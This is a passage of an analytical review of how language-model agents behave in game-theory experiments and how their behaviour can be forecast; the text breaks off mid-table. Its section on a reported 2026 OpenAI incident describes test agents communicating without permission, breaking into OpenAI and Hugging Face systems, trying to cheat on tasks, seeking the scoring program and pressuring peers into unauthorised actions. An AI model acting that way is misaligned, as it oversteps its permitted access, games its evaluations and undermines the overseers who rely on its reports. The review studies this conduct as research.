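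Chen and colleagues did include a control run without extremists in their last test, a five-round prisoner's dilemma in which the extremists always defected. GPT-5.5's overall cooperation rate was 95 per cent without them and 83 per cent with them. Five constant defectors among 104 agents would alone lower the rate to about 91 per cent, so the other agents must have cooperated less. This effect was much smaller than the shifts in opinion.

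Persuasion can also work one to one. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent to make another's beliefs more extreme. The target played a person drawn from an American social survey. These targets came to hold the belief under discussion more strongly, and said they would do more for it, than targets that had a neutral conversation about the same belief. The effect was larger for beliefs that already mattered to the target, and it spread to related beliefs.

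Most of the beliefs were everyday ones, such as the benefits of spending time outdoors. The study measured how strongly a target held a belief and what it would do for that belief, but did not place targets on a political scale. The influencing agent was also following an instruction, so the experiment shows that agents can be influenced, but not how often an agent would try to influence another without being told to.

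### A shift without anyone arguing

Agents' political views can change even when nobody mentions politics. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played a worker on a team that summarised technical documents. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents but rejected adequate work from the rest five or six times, saying only that it still fell short of the requirements. Every agent then answered a survey about politics and society.

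Agents given the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system they worked under. The change was small, about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, and was largest for a statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. The researchers also varied pay, sometimes setting it by a coin flip, and whether the manager was polite or curt, but neither made much difference.

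In a smaller follow-up, each agent wrote a note for a future copy of itself. Copies that received a note from an agent that had done repetitive work showed some of the same shift, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions.

The researchers suggest that the models were playing the role of a worker with a bad job, which is common in their training text. They also found signs that some agents realised they were being tested. Whether the agents became more extreme depends on where they started, because doubting the system moves a contented agent towards the centre of such a scale and a discontented one away from it.

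### What an incentive would have to change

Agents can move away from the centre together even if none of them starts at an extreme or argues for one. In these experiments, a factual question, the wording of a statement or a tedious task was enough to cause this. The shift was large for factual questions and slight for tedious tasks.

Agents split into two camps only when the researchers had given them opposing views at the start, and agents that began neutral stayed together. Group labels, committed personas and selective listening kept the opposing views apart, and in GPT-4.1 the gap grew. GPT-4.1's agents also moved apart without labels or discussion, so group labels aren't always necessary, but these agents did need opposing personas.

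A majority went against its own leaning only when the agents' starting positions were lopsided or a minority never changed position. The minority needed ranged from perhaps one agent in 104 to more than any number the researchers tried.

Any experiment that rewards agents for winning supporters should therefore compare them with the same agents unrewarded, both in discussion and alone. If a researcher promised GPT-4.1's agents a point per follower and their spread rose from 0.47 to 0.60, the rise could not be attributed to competition, because the same agents spread just as far when they answered a survey alone. The same rise in Claude Opus 5's agents would be strong evidence that the reward had an effect, because without one they converge whether or not they talk. The clearest test would start from neutral personas, since no model's agents have yet split into camps from there.

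## Separating the effects of incentives, pretraining and fine-tuning

Comparing the same agents with and without a reward shows how the reward changes their behaviour, but not why they behave as they do without it. Suppose two models each cooperate in 55 per cent of games. One may have learned a strong tendency to cooperate from human writing, then lost much of it when its developer rewarded defection in fine-tuning. The other may have had no tendency either way until its developer slightly rewarded cooperation in fine-tuning. If both developers dropped those rewards when training the next version, the first model would cooperate far more often than the second.

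### How a training reward changes a starting tendency

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what reinforcement learning aims at when developers penalise a model for moving away from where it started. Training of this kind tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have shifted, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible result gives each response the probability

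new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With two actions, a model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of cooperating. If defection earns 2 units more reward and β is 1, training multiplies those odds by exp(−2), or about 0.135. This reduces them to about 1.22 to 1, so the model cooperates 55 per cent of the time. With a stronger penalty (β = 2), it would cooperate 77 per cent of the time, and with a weaker one (β = 0.5), 14 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent and earns 0.2 units more for cooperating also ends at 55 per cent when β is 1.

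Researchers who know the rewards can separate a model's starting tendency from its sensitivity to rewards by training copies of it with different rewards. Both models in the table end at 55 per cent when defection earns 2 extra units, but not when it earns 4 extra units.

| Cooperation before training | β | After training, defection earns 2 more | After training, defection earns 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
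| 90% | 1 | 55% | 14% |
| 77% | 2 | 55% | 31% |

Each extra unit of reward changes the log odds by 1/β, so in principle two training runs with different rewards are enough to separate the effect of reward from the model's starting tendency. The change in log odds between the runs gives the sensitivity to reward, and extending the line back to a reward difference of zero gives the starting tendency. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models, because companies seldom publish the rewards they used.

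Under the formula, the same audience could make one model mostly extreme and leave another mostly moderate, depending on how often each took extreme positions at the start. Suppose the audience's votes give extreme posts 2 units more reward than moderate ones, and β is 1. A model that starts out extreme in 1 per cent of its posts would end at 7 per cent, while one that starts at 20 per cent would end at 65 per cent.

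Real training only approximates this formula, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats as a limit. The paper also notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the starting tendency disappears.

The formula applies to training rewards, not to payoffs stated in a prompt. Changing "5 points" to "7 points" in a prompt changes the text but not the model, and the model's response need not follow an exponential curve. When Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a game by the same number, Grok's cooperation rose, fell and rose again as the number grew, which no single value of β could produce.

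### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Affonso inferred from the behaviour of finished models that their skill at competitive games comes from pretraining and their differences in cooperation from fine-tuning. A more direct test compares versions of one model from different stages of its training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. It tested each family's pretrained or "base" version, a version fine-tuned on examples, and a later version that the developer had also trained on preferences or rewards.

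Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with a stated 99 per cent chance of another round and the goal of maximising long-run points. The table shows average cooperation when the agents could see up to 40 past rounds. The first figure in each cell is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second for the least favourable.

| Game | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
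|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% to 57% | 43% to 34% | 42% to 31% |
| Shared resource: take less or more | 68% to 66% | 31% to 27% | 24% to 20% |
| Donation: pay to benefit two others | 54% to 54% | 16% to 13% | 12% to 9% |
| Volunteer: one volunteer is enough for all | 81% to 70% | 52% to 42% | 46% to 34% |

Fine-tuning made these smaller models less cooperative, and most of the drop came from training on examples, before any training on preferences or rewards. Affonso attributes most differences in cooperation to the preference and reward stage, which may be true of large commercial models but does not fit the results for these ones.

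The fine-tuned models also responded more to the stated payoffs. In the public goods game, their cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points as contributing became more costly, compared with 3 points for the base models. In a game where contributing pays as long as enough others contribute, the fine-tuned models still contributed 70 to 85 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought these models somewhat closer to what an incentive-based forecast assumes.

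The base models' higher cooperation is harder to interpret. In the donation game they cooperated 54 per cent of the time regardless of the payoffs, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice. A model that doesn't understand the game could cooperate as often as one with a mild preference for helping. The base models did respond to payoffs in the volunteer game, so they were not choosing at random in every game.

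Fine-tuning also changed how the models used the history of play. Showing them 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point for the base models, 8 points for models trained on examples and 11 points for models trained on preferences or rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that withdraws after a defection gives its partner a reason to withdraw too. Because every player in a game was the same version of the model, a small change in one agent's habits could grow over 200 rounds.

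A single decision can be a misleading test of what fine-tuning has done. In a one-round public goods game, training on preferences or rewards raised cooperation by about 9 points compared with training on examples alone, but this gain disappeared in the 200-round game. In the volunteer game, a 3-point gain became a 7-point loss, and the change was in the same direction in all seven families.

To remove the effect of different histories, the researchers gave every version the same past records and changed the instructions about the future. One prompt described the current round as the last, and the other gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and a goal of maximising the long-run score. In the shared-resource game, the second prompt raised restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 after training on examples and 25 after training on preferences or rewards. In the public goods game, the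 second prompt made almost no difference on average. Fine-tuning can make a model more responsive to future incentives in one game without doing so in another.

Later training can also reverse part of the change. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, one of the seven families, had further published training stages. A stage that rewarded following instructions raised its average cooperation in both single decisions and long games, but its cooperation still fell more than the base model's when the agents saw a longer history.

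Pretraining also teaches a model how people behave, which is different from giving it a tendency to behave that way. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared how well base and fine-tuned versions from 23 model families predicted human choices in four kinds of game. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both versions had identical prompts, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as it predicted worse, so formatting cannot explain the result. The paper links the base models' advantage to the history that builds up in repeated games. A developer who wants to forecast how people will play might therefore do better with a base model, even if the fine-tuned version will act as the agent.

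### Fine-tuning a model towards a known preference

Comparing released models still leaves many differences between training stages uncontrolled. Researchers have more control when they choose the fine-tuning examples themselves. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one to be selfish and one to follow a moral rule.

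Their main game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. In the version where defection is most tempting, if the first player cooperates, the second can either cooperate, which gives both players 45 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. There are no later rounds. The table gives cooperation rates for this choice and average rates across six sets of payoffs.

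| Player | First move, average | After cooperation, average | After cooperation, most tempting payoffs | After defection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 90% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 32% | 6% |

GPT-4o cooperated about three times as often as people did, both when moving first and when replying to cooperation. Fear of retaliation can't explain its replies, since the game ended after them. With the most tempting payoffs, it usually gave up half of a possible 90 points by cooperating, far more than the two points that the Claude models gave up in Affonso's last rounds against tit-for-tat. The points were hypothetical, but changing their stated value from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars per point made no difference.

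Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as largely insensitive to incentives. People cooperated more as mutual cooperation became more rewarding, while GPT-4o cooperated close to 100 per cent of the time throughout. But their own estimates allow another explanation. In the formula they fitted to GPT-4o's choices, the value of an outcome is its own payoff minus 0.61 points for every point by which it finishes ahead. Taking 90 while the other player gets 10 is then worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, which is less than the 45 from cooperating. Cooperating is also worth more under the other five sets of payoffs, so an agent that carefully weighed the payoffs in this way would cooperate every time.

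A game in which mutual cooperation earned only 30 points could distinguish between these explanations. An agent with the fitted preference would defect, while one that always returned cooperation would not. GPT-4o's behaviour in a bargaining game suggests that it doesn't ignore payoffs altogether. It accepted 96 per cent of unequal offers that gave it 20 points but only 54 per cent of those that gave it 15, although rejecting either would have left it with 10.

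OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemma, without any fine-tuning by the researchers, and so behaved much like players who wanted only points. GPT-4o remained highly cooperative even when prompted to be purely self-interested. The difference in training between these models had a larger effect on cooperation than the prompt's description of what the agent should want.

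The researchers created the selfish and moral versions by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 400 examples for each. Every example contained a version of the two-step prisoner's dilemma, a calculation and an answer. The answers in the selfish examples maximised the player's own expected points. The calculations in the moral examples gave half the weight to the player's own expected points and half to what that player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

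The moral version learned some of this logic. With the most tempting payoffs, two players who always return cooperation get 45 each. If both instead exploit a cooperative first mover, each gets 90 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 50. The rule therefore favours defection, and the model returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time. In the next set of payoffs, mutual cooperation gave each player 55 while exploitation still averaged 50, and the model returned cooperation every time.

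The selfish version's perfect record of defecting as second player overstates what it learned. When moving first, it always cooperated, even though its stated expectations made defection more profitable. With the most tempting payoffs, it expected about half of opponents to return cooperation and 47 per cent to cooperate after a defection. Under those expectations, cooperating first would earn about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. The researchers had chosen many training examples in which cooperating first was the best choice, and the model seems to have copied that choice without doing the calculation that justified it.

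Fine-tuning on this one game also affected how the models set prices as competing sellers. With a prompt that emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price, the original GPT-4o charged somewhat more, and the moral version charged less than the equilibrium price. This last result doesn't follow from the moral rule behind the training examples. Both sellers would earn more if both priced slightly above the equilibrium, so a seller that cared what would happen if its rival did the same should charge more than the equilibrium price.

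### Changing a choice from inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model for what produces a choice. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can change these numbers while keeping the prompt and weights fixed, to test whether a particular pattern of activations affects the decision.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. They raised the strength of one pattern, at a single point in a late layer, through 20 values. As they did, the model's probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma rose from 0 to about 0.93, and it still wrote fluently. The pattern can therefore control the choice between two actions in this model.

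They also estimated which action the model favoured at each layer. It favoured defection through about the first three-quarters of the layers, rose to a 95 per cent probability of cooperation near the end, and finished at 39 per cent. The base model showed the same late shift towards cooperation, so instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) changed the strength of the shift but did not create it. Finding the same shift before and after fine-tuning is better evidence that pretraining can supply a cooperative tendency than a base model's cooperation rate alone.

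However, the signal depended on the words "cooperate" and "defect". Three larger models always cooperated when they had to answer immediately with one of those words. When the researchers replaced the words with "circle" and "square", the larger models' cooperation fell to 36–52 per cent, and the late pull in the small model disappeared. These models may have learned something in pretraining closer to an association with the word "cooperate" than a general concern for other players.

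The paper's explanation of how the larger models behave also conflicts with its own results. The paper says that the final estimates match how three models play after reasoning step by step, but the largest Llama model, whose final estimate was 82 per cent in favour of cooperation, almost always defected after reasoning. The estimates fit much better with how the models play when they answer immediately.

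When the researchers repeated their method on three fresh sets of prompts, they could not find the controlling pattern again. The new patterns closely matched one another but had almost nothing in common with the original. Setting the new pattern to its highest value raised the probability of cooperation to no more than 51 per cent. The original pattern controls this model's choice, but the method for finding such patterns is not yet reliable.

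Other work has found patterns that carry over between games. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took one from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another. In a trust game, adding the pattern raised the share of its money that the model invested from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 2.8 per cent. The same changes barely affected the model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles, so the pattern did not simply make every number larger. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's summary, the altruism patterns in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) increased generous play across six games but worked less well in reverse.

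These experiments identify a cause inside a finished model, but usually not the training that produced it. Researchers could test the same pattern in versions of a model saved throughout training. If the pattern already controlled cooperation in the base model, pretraining would be the likely source. If it began to do so only after a developer started rewarding fair answers, the reward would be a better explanation.

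### Whether models trained on rewards seek rewards

Even when a training reward clearly caused a behaviour, the model may not be pursuing the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning makes the computations that led to a high score more likely to recur. This does not imply that the resulting model represents the score or aims to raise it.

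Suppose a developer trains a model on the points it wins in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The model could learn to defect whenever it sees this game, to choose whatever earns the most points, or to do whatever the scoring program will reward. All three would get the same score in training. If the payoffs changed so that cooperation earned more points, a model that had learned the first would still defect, while one that had learned the second would cooperate. If the scoring program had a bug, only a model that had learned the third would look for a way to exploit it.

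Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without having an explicit idea of reward. Turner expects training to produce such agents much less readily than many people had assumed. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from its scores, without learning a model of its environment to plan with. These include PPO, which developers have often used to fine-tune language models.

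*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. The clearest example is an agent that predicts the future reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. A capable language model might also learn to aim at a high score without a built-in planning method, if it can work out how developers score its answers and training keeps rewarding answers based on that reasoning.

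Turner's argument still rules out the common inference that a model will seek votes in every setting because its developer rewarded audience votes. The model may have learned a style that won votes in training and may keep using it when another style would win more. To forecast its behaviour with a new audience, researchers would need to test it on audiences whose preferences differ from the training audience's.

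### Agents that gave up their own scores

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a hard case for both sides of that argument. Agents in the company's internal cybersecurity tests communicated without permission and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Some agents gave up their own scores to help others.

Much of the agents' behaviour looked like reward-seeking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they tried to cheat on their tasks and reasoned at length about how the company would grade them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examines the agents' written reasoning. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour found that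 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, while only 21 gave reasons such as helping their peers. The researchers had little time to check these classifications. Even if they are accurate, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to sacrifice it.

One explanation, which makes the sacrifices much less surprising, is that some of the agents believed they had already lost any chance of a passing score. One wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero". Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of passing and expects its sacrifice to produce two extra passes among the others. It would make the sacrifice even if it valued each of their scores at just over half a per cent of its own. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents had misunderstood the scoring and could in fact have passed, so they gave up much more than they believed.

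Social pressure also played a part. One agent promised to help, reasoning that it should obey the collective. It then tried to delay, but went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its word. OpenAI found more generally that agents took on one another's goals, and that one agent, despite doubts about an unauthorised action, continued after another told it to. Developers train models to follow instructions, and these agents may have treated their peers' messages as instructions. But some agents volunteered, so pressure can't explain every case.

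Human writing is another possible source of this behaviour. It contains many stories of people who make sacrifices for their comrades, and some of the agents described their choices in terms of fairness or altruism. A model that takes itself to be part of a struggling team might act like the people in those stories. But this explanation would fit almost any behaviour, since human writing also contains many stories of people who save themselves. It also doesn't explain why, as OpenAI reports, unauthorised communication became more common during one of the reinforcement-learning runs used to train the main model in the incident, since pretraining was already over by then.

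That increase fits better with an effect of later training. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and communicate, and believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents carried this behaviour into settings where they were supposed to work alone. If such training also rewards agents for their group's total score, it could teach them to make sacrifices. Suppose an agent can give up a 50 per cent chance of passing to raise the chances of four others by 20 percentage points each. On average, the sacrifice lowers its reward by 0.5 if it is rewarded for its own score, but raises it by 4 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 if it is rewarded for the group's total. Training on the total would make the sacrifice more likely, and the habit could persist in a test that scores each agent separately. Turner's argument allows for this, because a model can keep doing what was rewarded in training after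 the rewards stop.

Training agents together can change how they treat one another. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained with Advantage Alignment earned higher group payoffs in social dilemmas and still resisted exploitation by greedy agents. But OpenAI has not said whether the agents in its incident had trained on shared rewards, and its explanation concerns communication rather than sacrifice.

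Multi-agent training is the most plausible reason these agents treated strangers as a team, but that training need not have involved shared rewards. Once they saw themselves as a team, believing that their own scores were lost would have made them think they had little to lose by sacrificing themselves, and pressure would have persuaded some that hesitated. The agents' written reasons are only partial evidence for this account, because a model may not accurately describe what caused its choice. Researchers with access to the models could test these explanations in a harmless group task by changing one condition at a time.

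| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the agent's own score is lost | Tell the agent that it can still pass | Fewer sacrifices |
| Pressure from other agents | Remove their requests but leave the information about how to help | Fewer sacrifices |
| Human examples in pretraining | Describe the others as unrelated programs instead of teammates | Fewer sacrifices, even in versions without multi-agent training |
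| Shared rewards in training | Train one copy on its own score and another on the group's total | More sacrifices by the second copy |

The last test matters most for forecasting. If shared rewards produced the sacrifices, a forecast based on each agent's own score would fail for a reason the developer, who chose the reward, could have known in advance.

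## How well different forecasts hold in new settings

Knowing which reward produced a behaviour helps with forecasting only if the behaviour carries over to untested situations. A rule that researchers devise after seeing some results will usually fit those results, so a better test is whether it also predicts behaviour in other games or models that they did not use to devise it. Equilibrium has an advantage here because, in a game with a single equilibrium, the payoffs alone determine the forecast. The other forecasting methods all need some information about how players have behaved before.

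### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k theory assumes that players choose the best reply to what they expect others to do, but not that their expectations are correct. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player assumes the others are level-0 and chooses the best reply to them, a level-2 player assumes the others are level-1, and so on.

The standard example is the guessing game, in which players name a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. Players at each higher level guess two-thirds of the average guess one level down, which gives 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. At the Nash equilibrium everyone guesses 0, because if everyone guessed the same higher number, a player would gain by guessing lower. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with people in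 the 1990s, their first guesses averaged about 37, much closer to level 1 than to equilibrium.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, applied the theory to six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Teo proposes that each model has a level that depends on its size and the kind of game and stays fixed during play. Larger models tended to guess lower, but only after Teo excluded two of the six, and only at three of the five settings for how random the output is. The remaining four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

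One of the two exceptions was the largest model, which guessed 44.44 at every setting. That is less than one step of reasoning from 50, but two steps from 100, because 44.44 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. The model may have ruled out guesses above 66.7 because the average cannot exceed 100, and then ruled out guesses above 44.4 because the average of the remaining guesses cannot exceed 66.7. A model's level of reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its reasoning started.

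Teo's other game was a public goods game with four players, ten rounds and 20 tokens per player in each round. In earlier experiments, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but at four of the five randomness settings it contributed as usual even in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Affonso's larger models often defected in the last round, so this may be a limitation of smaller models.

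These results suggest that the largest Qwen model responds to the type of game and ignores which round it is in. They only weakly support level-k theory. Each contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, so every level above 0 predicts zero contributions, and a forecaster has to add a preference for cooperation to explain the remaining contributions.

Teo also did not use the levels from these two games to predict a third game or another family of models. Results from other models vary widely. Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* placed several types of agent between levels 0 and 1, while Teo cites an experiment in which leading models guessed around 18, which is between levels 2 and 3. A forecaster would have to measure each new model's level before using that level in a forecast.

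### Textbook answers and human habits

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies that compared models with people. It proposes that a person's choice is the rational answer plus a correction, δ, for limited reasoning ability. On this account, a model's δ is close to zero because its training data includes worked solutions to well-known games, so it reproduces the rational answer.

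One of the reviewed studies contradicts this. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people, so the model was further than people from the textbook answer, which is never to cooperate. Qwen's steady contributions to the public goods game are also hard to explain this way. Teo further predicts that models will make mistakes unlike human ones in games absent from the training text. Teo suggests searching public training data to confirm that a game is new before trying it, but leaves that experiment to later work.

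Human behaviour can be used to forecast what models do. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, gave three small open models 121 single-round games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5, while the other two payoffs varied. The table shows how closely each model's cooperation rates correlated with those of people and of the Nash equilibrium. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

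| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Human play predicted the behaviour of Llama and Mistral better than equilibrium did, but equilibrium was the better predictor for Qwen. The three models are about the same size, so a forecaster could not have used size to choose between the two predictors.

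The two guides can differ even when cooperating always earns a player more. Suppose that a player who defects on a cooperator gets 9 and the cooperator gets 6. Cooperating is then dominant, since it earns 10 instead of 9 against a cooperator and 6 instead of 5 against a defector, so the equilibrium forecast is that everyone cooperates. But a player who mainly wants to finish ahead of the other will defect, and the festival's researchers classified 30 per cent of their players this way. They found that another 58 per cent followed rules that favour cooperation here, and 12 per cent had no clear pattern. If those 12 per cent cooperate half the time, the forecast is 64 per cent cooperation instead of 100.

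When Cera Palatsi and colleagues simply asked Llama for its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they revised the prompt by hand, made the model reason in steps and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors. Even then, Llama's rates typically differed from people's by about 18 percentage points. The researchers also had Llama play 320 games with payoffs outside the original range, and registered a plan for testing its predictions on people. Until someone carries out that plan, Llama has only been shown to match human results that the researchers already had.

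### Cooperating with a copy

Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested forecasts on held-back behaviour, using seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions in game-theoretic scenarios. Their method used a model's choices in five to ten scenarios to explain 51 per cent of the variation in its held-back behaviour on average, and 70 per cent at best. This is the strongest evidence that a few trials can forecast a model's later choices. Affonso found that cooperation can change a great deal between generations, so the trials would need repeating for each new version.

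Za and colleagues also found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to choose as it did, not on loyalty to its own kind, which would have made it favour the copy.

An agent that cares only about its own points can have good reason to cooperate with a player that is likely to make the same choice it does. If two agents are certain to make the same choice in the standard prisoner's dilemma, they earn 3 points each by cooperating and 1 point each by defecting. If the other player makes the same choice only with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

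Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice. Its choice does not cause the other player's, so it should defect, as the usual dominance argument implies. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should also treat its choice as evidence of what the other player will choose. A self-interested agent can then have reason to cooperate with a copy of itself, even though cooperation departs from the Nash equilibrium. A forecaster needs to know which way a model reasons, but does not have to settle the dispute.

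Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turned this reasoning into a forecast. They assume that when an agent changes its plan, a similar agent makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps to the old plan. If two agents with the *CoopEval* payoffs both plan to cooperate and one considers defecting, defecting would earn it 1 point if the other also defects and 3 if not, for an average of 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b), or 3 − 2b. When b is above one half, this is less than the 2 points from cooperating, so cooperation should be stable.

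The researchers told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0, reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent at a score of 80, then fell to zero. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about the two players' joint welfare, as the self-interested explanation would predict. But Kundu and colleagues developed their theory partly from this reasoning, so the theory's agreement with these models is not an independent test.

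Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores when the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score carries no information about the other player's choice, so even evidential decision theory gives no reason to cooperate. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 about 67 per cent.

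Models can also overestimate how similar they are. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from how often two models agreed on a very hard exam, the similarity scores were low and players earned 1.02 points on average, almost the same as if all had defected. When the models judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they earned 1.62. They did better with the inflated scores because enough of their partners also cooperated. A partner that always defects, as GPT-5.4 mini did, would earn 3 points against each of them, and they would earn none.

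### From payoffs to stories

Safety researchers want to forecast decisions that come with a story and consequences. *GT-HarmBench*, by Cobben and colleagues, tests 15 models on 1,535 such decisions, which cover six kinds of game and are based on entries in a catalogue of AI risks.

Models shown only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time. When they saw the stories without numbers, they cooperated 47 per cent of the time, so the equilibrium forecast was right in only about half of cases. Adding numbers to the stories moved most models part of the way back towards the equilibrium action. Equilibrium forecasts therefore work best in games without stories, where researchers usually test them.

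The other games show whether a model's cooperation in one situation predicts its cooperation in another. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both join a risky shared effort, but either can take a smaller, safe payoff instead. Joining is the best reply to a partner who joins, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in this game. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated.

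| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |

Across all 15 models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has a correlation of about 0.5 with cooperation in each of the other games, so it explains roughly a quarter of the variation between models. A model's general tendency to cooperate is therefore of limited use in forecasting what it will do in another game. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated mostly where doing so could raise its own payoff, as a payoff-following agent would. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in games where doing so lowered its own payoff than in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating could raise it.

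One result fits level-k reasoning well. Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts to some Chicken stories, so that each side expected the other to swerve. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Going straight is the best reply to someone who will swerve, but the models often failed to consider that the other side had the same reason to go straight. The researchers were not testing level-k theory, so this explanation came after the results.

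### Simulated towns

The hardest setting so far is a set of simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five towns for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as voting on laws, giving away credits, punching one another, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The rules prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception. Agents that ran out of energy died. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models.

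No one could write out a payoff table for such a town, so equilibrium gives no usable forecast. Results on the *GT-HarmBench* stories give a better one. The table compares these results with the share of each model's actions in the towns that were punches, thefts or arson. Claude's story result comes from the previous version, Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma stories | Violations, own town | Violations, mixed town | Survivors, own town |
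|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |
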